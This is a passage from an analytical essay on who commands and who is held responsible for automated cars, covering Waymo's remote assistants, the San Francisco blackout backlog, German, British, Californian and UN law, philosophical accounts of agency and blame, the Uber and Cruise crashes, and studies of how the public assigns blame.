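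If the answer did release the car, the assistant passes most of the tests of command. Waymo had authorised the assistant to answer, the car was waiting and the answer took effect. The assistant either had poor information or misread good information, but neither rules out command. It is unclear whether the assistant understood that "No" meant "go". Waymo trains its assistants with recordings of real events, so they probably know what the cars do with their answers. If this assistant knew, then the answer gave the car permission, even though it was worded as a fact. If the assistant thought the job was just labelling pictures, then the assistant did not give permission, and the decision belongs more to the people who designed the prompt.

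### The night the questions piled up

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the Austin case, Waymo's remote assistants couldn't answer requests from its cars quickly enough during a power cut in San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the ADS sometimes sends a request to an assistant to confirm that it should go, and waits for the reply.

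Waymo described the sequence of events in its filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots. Mayor Daniel Lurie later said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the road. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

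Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on. In the rest, at most 63 cases, staff had to retrieve the car by hand, though some of these cars were parked out of the way. Emergency workers moved two cars themselves.

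Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all these stops. Some may have resulted from erratic drivers or ordinary queues, and the company says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help. This caveat is reasonable, but it also weakens the 96% figure as evidence of independence, because a car that drove on after an assistant said "go" counts the same as one that proceeded without help.

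Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, considered three explanations soon afterwards in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The phone network might have failed, the cars might have rejected everything the assistants suggested, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. He added an update to the article in which Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. The backlog supports either bad queue management or a shortage of assistants.

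A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose that 40 assistants are free to deal with dark signals and each takes 20 seconds to answer, so together they can handle 120 requests a minute. Each car drives for a minute before it meets another signal it is unsure about. With up to 160 cars in the area, the assistants keep up and each stop lasts 20 seconds. With 400 cars, requests queue and the average stop lasts 2 minutes and 20 seconds, so the streets fill with stationary cars even though no assistant has given a wrong answer or refused to help.

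Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. The company can also mark a whole district as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. Marking a district moves some command from the assistants to whoever marks the map, since one instruction to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate confirmations.

The blackout also raised doubts about what the cars do while they wait. Smith argues that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 may be a more accurate label than Level 4. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. That is a fair demand in San Francisco, because an earthquake could cut off the phone network and leave the assistants unable to answer. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull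 over without a connection, but there may be no such place on a street full of debris and stranded traffic.

### Power or advice?

The senator's office concludes that assistants "command significant power over AVs". Waymo's letter describes an assistant's reply as data or advice that the ADS can use or reject. Each description fits some of the requests that assistants answer.

An assistant who checks whether the last passenger left rubbish on the seat makes no driving decision. When an assistant proposes a path around an obstacle, the ADS still chooses when and exactly how to move, and may refuse the proposal. Waymo's description is accurate in these cases. TÜV SÜD, an auditing firm, examined Waymo's programme in 2025 and, according to Waymo, confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit also considered whether the work counted as assistance or remote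 driving. It is useful evidence that assistants in Michigan and the Philippines are not steering the cars. It doesn't show how often an assistant's answer decides what the car does, because an assistant can make a tactical decision without steering.

An assistant can make that kind of decision at a dark junction. If the car waits for confirmation, it is at level 5 on Sheridan's scale and stays where it is until the assistant confirms. The school bus prompt may have worked in the same way. In these cases, assistants have power over whether the car moves, even though the software carries out the movement.

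Remote assistants can't intervene on their own initiative. A Waymo assistant can't search the fleet for cars in trouble and stop one. An ADS may classify a closed lane as open with high confidence and never send a request. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, said after the blackout that remote operations exist so that people are available when the system doesn't respond as it should. She wants federal rules that would guarantee backup staff in a catastrophe. More staff would have shortened the queues in San Francisco, but they would not help a car that fails to detect its own error unless the company also asked them to monitor the cars.

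If one person watched each car continuously, Waymo would need some 3,000 people on duty instead of 70. People who watch a screen for hours while nothing happens also tend to stop noticing things. The companies can reasonably say that an assistant will answer one clear question better without having spent hours watching the road first.

An assistant has neither kind of influence in an emergency manoeuvre. Waymo says that its requests are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. In the earlier example of a child 20 metres ahead, the car had to start braking within 0.57 seconds. Waymo's round-trip latency from the United States would take up 0.30 seconds of that, leaving 0.27 seconds for a person to see the child, understand and respond. From the Philippines, it would leave 0.07 seconds. The assistant can't supply information either, because a car that waited for a reply before braking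 would have hit the child before the reply arrived. In Santa Monica, the assistant became involved after the collision, starting with a call to the emergency services.

An assistant can still affect whether an emergency arises. A child who has crossed in front of a school bus may walk into the path of a car that should have been stopped. If that had happened in Austin, the assistant who answered "No" would have helped put the car in the child's path and could not have stopped the car.

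## Who the law puts in charge, and who is blamed

If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child, her parents could have blamed the assistant who answered "No", the company that ran the car or the engineers who designed the prompt. Lawmakers try to settle such questions in advance by giving people and companies legal roles. Some roles carry duties that require directing the car, such as approving a manoeuvre or switching the system off. Others only require someone to pay, even if they had no influence over the crash.

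### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, sets common traffic rules for the countries that have joined it. Article 8 requires that every moving vehicle have a driver and that "every driver shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". The second requirement had raised doubts even about driver assistance by the time carmakers made the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013).

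Lawyers can read "driver" in several ways. *New Technologies and Old Treaties* sets out a strict reading, in which only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver. On that reading, at least some automated cars would have no driver, and the treaty required somebody to have direct control of every car.

Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, removed the difficulty without settling which reading was correct. In the text the United Nations circulated, the requirement of a driver is "deemed to be satisfied" while a car uses an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with national law and any applicable international rules. This applies only in the country whose rules the car meets.

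The article lets countries treat the requirement for a driver as met when no driver exists, without making anyone else the driver. The British government helped to draft it, and the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) explains that each country can decide how to ensure that somebody or something still fulfils a driver's usual duties. Who is in charge therefore depends on national law. The United States never joined this convention. It belongs to the older Geneva convention of 1949, which also requires a driver and has no such amendment.

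### Germany's technical supervisor

German law comes closest to putting a person in command of a Level 4 car. Under the Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in *§§ 1* by the legal publisher Haufe online, anyone who switches on and uses a Level 3 system still counts as the driver, even while not steering. At Level 4, the act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, who must be a human being and not a company.

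The supervisor has two main powers, which *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, sets out. She can approve a manoeuvre when the car has stopped and can't go on within the rules, and she can deactivate the ADS at any time, after which the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. The act also tells engineers what to build so that she can use these powers:

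- The car must propose possible manoeuvres and send her the data that she needs to judge them.
- It must tell her early enough when it needs her approval or needs her to switch it off.
- It must stop safely if the connection to her fails.
- It must check any manoeuvre that she specifies, and refuse it if it would endanger people.

These requirements closely match the five tests of command. The act gives the supervisor authority, information, time and effect, but leaves the final say to the car when someone's safety is at stake. She can always stop the car, but she can't make it do something it calculates to be dangerous. She has no part in emergency manoeuvres, because the act requires the car to drive without constant monitoring.

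The act also requires that passengers be able to deactivate the ADS at any time, so a passenger in Elliot Slade's position on the freeway would have had a legal right to a working stop control.

The act assigns financial liability separately from these powers. The keeper, the person or company that runs the car at its own expense, must pay for the harm it causes even if nobody did anything wrong. The only exception is force majeure, which generally doesn't include software faults. For automated driving, the limit on compensation for injuries is €10 million, twice the usual figure. The supervisor pays only if she carelessly or deliberately neglected her duties, and unlike an ordinary driver, she doesn't have to prove that she wasn't at fault.

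Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observed that the law puts most of the responsibility on keepers, and that someone who wanted a car only for private use could hardly meet its demands. For example, the keeper has to inspect the car every day before it sets out. The German model therefore suits companies with fleets, but it has hardly been tried. The Level 4 rules date from 2021, and on 27 April 2026 the federal motor transport authority said that no car in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit.

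### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates three roles with titles that can mislead:

- An authorised self-driving entity is the company, usually the manufacturer or developer, that vouches for the car. It must make sure that the car goes on driving safely and legally.
- A no-user-in-charge operator is a licensed company that runs journeys on which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive. It must detect problems on those journeys and respond to them.
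- A user-in-charge is a person in the car who is in a position to control it but isn't doing so.

Despite its name, the role of "user-in-charge" mostly protects the person who holds it. While the ADS is driving, she can't be convicted of offences such as speeding or dangerous driving that arise from how the car drives. She has no driving duties until the car signals her to take over, and she must then do so if it gives her enough time. She remains responsible throughout for matters such as insurance.

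The act goes further, defining a car as travelling "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. If a company had somebody watch each car, ready to press a stop button, its cars would not be autonomous under the act. Parliament seems to have wanted to prevent companies from advertising a car as self-driving while relying on a person to catch its mistakes.

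An earlier act of 2018 makes the insurer pay injured victims when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself. The insurer has to pay first, even though it never designed, inspected or directed the car, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full 2024 act in the second half of 2027, and would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, nobody holds the three roles in late 2026, although the act defines them.

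### California and the United Nations

California already has thousands of driverless rides an hour, but its legal definition of who operates the car is awkward. The Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a robotaxi, this might be the dispatcher. But a passenger who presses a button to start her ride also sets the car in motion, and it would be strange to treat her as its operator.

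In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. California also requires manufacturers to show that they can pay up to $5 million in damages.

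Under California's rules, most commands go from the state to the manufacturer, through permits, approved areas and emergency geofences. The state's new conditions for remote drivers don't apply until 2028.

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) explains that the forum added the same rules to two agreements. Countries in one agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the other, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

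The rules are not yet in force in late 2026. WAM, the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, expected them to take effect in about a month in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object to the version with mutual recognition. That version fails if more than a fifth of them object.

The new rules refer to a human driver only as a standard of performance. WAM reports that an ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life, monitor the cars in service and record data for investigators. Because these are technical rules for approving vehicles, each country decides for itself who pays for a crash.

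The rules are vague about people who help the car remotely. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a proposal whose author found 19 references to remote functions in the text, with only "remote termination" defined. The experts could not agree on definitions for the guidance either. A proposed compromise in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were never meant to differ, and that both cover help with tactical functions while the ADS performs the whole driving task. Under that wording, a remote assistant who releases a waiting car is intervening even though the ADS is still doing all the driving.

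### Does a title bring command with it?

The table separates what each role requires a person or company to do from what it makes them pay for.

| Role | Duty that presupposes some command | Liability without fault or command |
|---|---|---|
| Technical supervisor, Germany | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the ADS | None |
| Keeper, Germany | Maintain the car, make sure that it has a supervisor | Pays for injuries up to €10 million |
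| User-in-charge, Britain | Take over after adequate warning | None; largely immune from driving offences |
| No-user-in-charge operator, Britain | Detect problems and respond to them | None arises from the role itself |
| Authorised self-driving entity, Britain | Keep the car's driving safe and legal | None arises from the role itself, but the regulator can act if the car drives badly |
| Insurer, Britain | None | Pays the victim first |
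| Manufacturer, California | Set limits on where the cars go, direct them away from emergencies | Depends on ordinary injury and product law |
| Manufacturer, United Nations rules | Manage safety, monitor cars in service | Left to national law |

One way to tell whether someone has command or just a title is to consider whether an hour's absence would change how a car drives. If the German supervisor leaves her desk, a car that needs her approval to pass a broken-down lorry stays where it is. Closing the British insurer's office would not affect how any car drives. The user-in-charge falls in between, because her absence makes no difference until the car signals her to take over.

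A law can give a person authority over a car, but the car must also be built to carry out that person's orders. Germany's approach works better than most because the same act that names the supervisor also requires the manufacturer to build a car she can stop. Without those technical requirements, she could be blamed when the car failed to respond to her.

### Nyholm's human commanders

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks that humans are in charge of automated cars whatever title the law gives them. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he objected to writers who treat such a car as acting on its own, and then worry that nobody can answer for what it does. He distinguished several kinds of agency, each limited to a particular domain:

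1. Basic agency is pursuing a goal on the basis of some representation of the surroundings.
2. Principled agency is doing this within rules, such as traffic law.
3. Supervised and deferential agency is doing it within rules and under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
4. Responsible agency also requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct in response.

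Nyholm thinks an automated car can have the third kind of agency but not the fourth. It works in partnership with the people who start, supervise and manage it. He compared this to an adult and a child robbing a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child may do much of the work, but we hold the adult responsible.

Nyholm would identify the responsible humans by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, and who monitors it and understands it best. When a driver supervises the car, she is the answer to many of these questions. For a robotaxi, the answer is mostly the company, which watches how its cars perform and updates their software.

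Roos de Jong replied in 2020 that this was too optimistic. A car's behaviour can't always be predicted or controlled, and a car can't respond to punishment, so people who want somebody punished for a death may find that nobody deserves it, even if the car is called a partner.

The bank robbery is also an imperfect comparison because the adult wants the bank robbed. In a closer comparison, an adult sends a child out for milk and the child knocks over a cyclist on the way. The adult commanded the errand but not the collision. We might still blame her for sending him if she knew that he ran around corners without looking.

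The supervising partner is also in command only if the cars actually defer to it. After Waymo tightened its cars' limits in November 2026, three more of them still drove into closed freeway lanes. On Nyholm's account, the company was the supervising partner throughout. But its cars were not yet avoiding closed lanes as it wanted, and a supervisor that can correct a car only after the next failure has weaker command than the word suggests.

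### A duty to intervene

If humans are supervisors, a lawmaker might be tempted to require the person in the car to watch the road and step in. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin considered that duty in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). Their objection runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for failing to prevent a crash only if she had a realistic chance of preventing it.
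2. In a fully automated car, crashes would be rare and hard to see coming, and people can't stay alert for hours with nothing to do.
3. So it would be unfair to blame the person in the car for failing to intervene.

They added that such a duty would remove much of the cars' benefit, since blind people and people too tired to drive could no longer use them alone. They accepted the duty for a period in which human intervention does prevent crashes. The experiments on taking over support the second premise in cases where a child runs into the road, but Slade's ride through the roadworks is a counterexample, because he saw the danger in time to act. The duty would still have been unfair to him, since he had no adequate way to fulfil it.

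Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also doubted that manufacturers should bear all the liability, because heavy liability might stop them from developing cars that save lives. They proposed that all users contribute through a tax or compulsory insurance. Everyone who uses an automated car exposes other people to much the same small risk, and only luck determines whose car hits somebody, so it would be unfair for the unlucky user to pay everything.

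The contribution could be small. In the invented example of route B, there are 4 injuries in 10 million trips. If each injury costs $2 million to compensate, that is 80 cents a trip, which a company could add to the fare.

The proposal shares the cost fairly, but it may weaken the incentive to prevent crashes. If every company's passengers paid the same 80 cents, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. Insurers could solve this by charging fleets according to their crash records. Either way, the passenger has no command over the car, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin don't claim that she does. They would have her pay because she took part in a risky activity.

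### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how the law or the public can blame a person for a system's failure even though that person had limited control over it. She compared the person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that a moral crumple zone absorbs blame and protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

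#### Tempe, March 2018

In the best-known road case, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, and her phone was streaming a television programme.

According to the NTSB's final report (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it lost the record of her previous path. Its designers had not provided for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the system identified an imminent collision. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car covered about 18 metres during that second. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency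 braking while its system was driving. Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

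Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had been looking away for much of the drive, and police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped well short of Herzberg. She had the authority and the time to stop the car, and its brake pedal worked. But Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, which left her alone to watch a system that seldom required her to act. The courts convicted only her, although other people had chosen the one-second delay and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

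#### A crash with no driver

A driverless robotaxi has no safety driver like Vasquez to blame for a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was meant to make the situation safer, and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had misjudged where the collision happened and did not detect that she was underneath.

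Nobody at Cruise ordered that manoeuvre, and no employee appears to have faced a criminal charge over it. California suspended the company's driverless permits. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving the federal regulator a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. The criminal case therefore concerned what people at Cruise told the government, which they did control, and not how the car drove.

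Removing the driver eliminates the most obvious "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it, but someone else, such as a remote assistant, could take her place. An assistant who presses "No" leaves a record of her name and the time, while a jury would find it harder to see the engineers' assumptions about how often assistants make mistakes. German law reduces this danger for supervisors by making them liable only for their own fault and letting victims claim from the vehicle's keeper.

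Cruise's case also shows how one crash can leave several gaps in responsibility. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci proposed dividing the responsibility gap into four: there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who has to account for it to the public, and nobody who feels bound to prevent the next crash. Compensation closes none of these gaps, since an insurer could pay the injured woman in full even if nobody could tell her why the car moved.

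### Whom people blame

Psychologists have used hypothetical crashes to test how the public assigns blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drove the car, and the secondary driver could override. In different versions a human or a machine filled each role, and participants judged how much blame each driver deserved.

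When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one that made it more. When both made mistakes, for instance when the machine failed to brake and the human failed to override it, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues inferred that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation and that national safety rules might have to make up for this.

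A Florida jury's decision in August 2025 partly fits that pattern. In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up his phone, and his car killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver and 33% on Tesla. But it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages on top of its share of the compensation, so it was not lenient toward Tesla overall.

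When the car drives itself completely, the pattern seems to reverse. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared an automated car with a human driver who makes a similar mistake. Across two studies, people blamed both less when the situation was difficult, but they blamed the automated car more than the human in every kind of situation.

People may even blame an automated car for a crash that somebody else caused. *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues, reported three experiments, with 5,002 participants in total, about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still judged its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of a human-driven car, in the same position. The researchers favour the explanation that an automated car attracts attention, so people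 more readily imagine how it could have avoided the crash.

These studies used short written stories, so participants' judgments may differ from those of jurors who have heard weeks of evidence. The studies also suggest that people may not perceive a responsibility gap where one exists. Participants found somebody to blame in each kind of crash, including crashes that the blamed party had not caused, so public blame is a poor guide to who could have directed the car.

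### From responsibility to command

It is tempting to settle who commands a driverless car by looking at who answers for it:

1. The law holds the company responsible for the crash.
2. Nobody can be responsible for something that they did not command.
3. So the company commanded what the car did.

The argument works only if "responsible" means the same thing in both premises. If it means having to pay, the second premise is false, and the mother who pays for her child's broken window and the British insurer are both counterexamples. If it means deserving blame, the second premise is more plausible, though people also deserve blame for carelessness. But then strict liability no longer supports the first premise, because it makes a company pay whether or not it deserves blame.

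Liability for fault is better evidence of command. A court that finds a German supervisor negligent has to decide that she neglected a duty, which usually means she could have performed it. But the finding is evidence of command only over what that duty covered. If she forgot to respond to a stationary car, she had command over whether it moved off, but not necessarily over its braking an hour earlier.

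Someone can also have command over the route without being liable for a crash. The California DMV gave a clear command over route choice when it barred Waymo's planner from every freeway in the state, but the department is unlikely to pay damages if a rerouted car hits somebody on a city street. Similarly, a passenger chooses the destination but normally owes nothing for a crash on the way.

Liability can still change what the cars do. Suppose a company bases *w*, the number of minutes its planner counts as equal to one injury, on its own costs, and values a minute of a passenger's time at 15 cents. If it pays $1 million for each injury, *w* is about 6.7 million and the planner picks route B, which is faster but more dangerous. If courts raise the payment to $2 million, *w* rises to about 13.3 million and the planner moves thousands of cars to route A, even though no court ordered the change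 and the judges may not know that the road exists.
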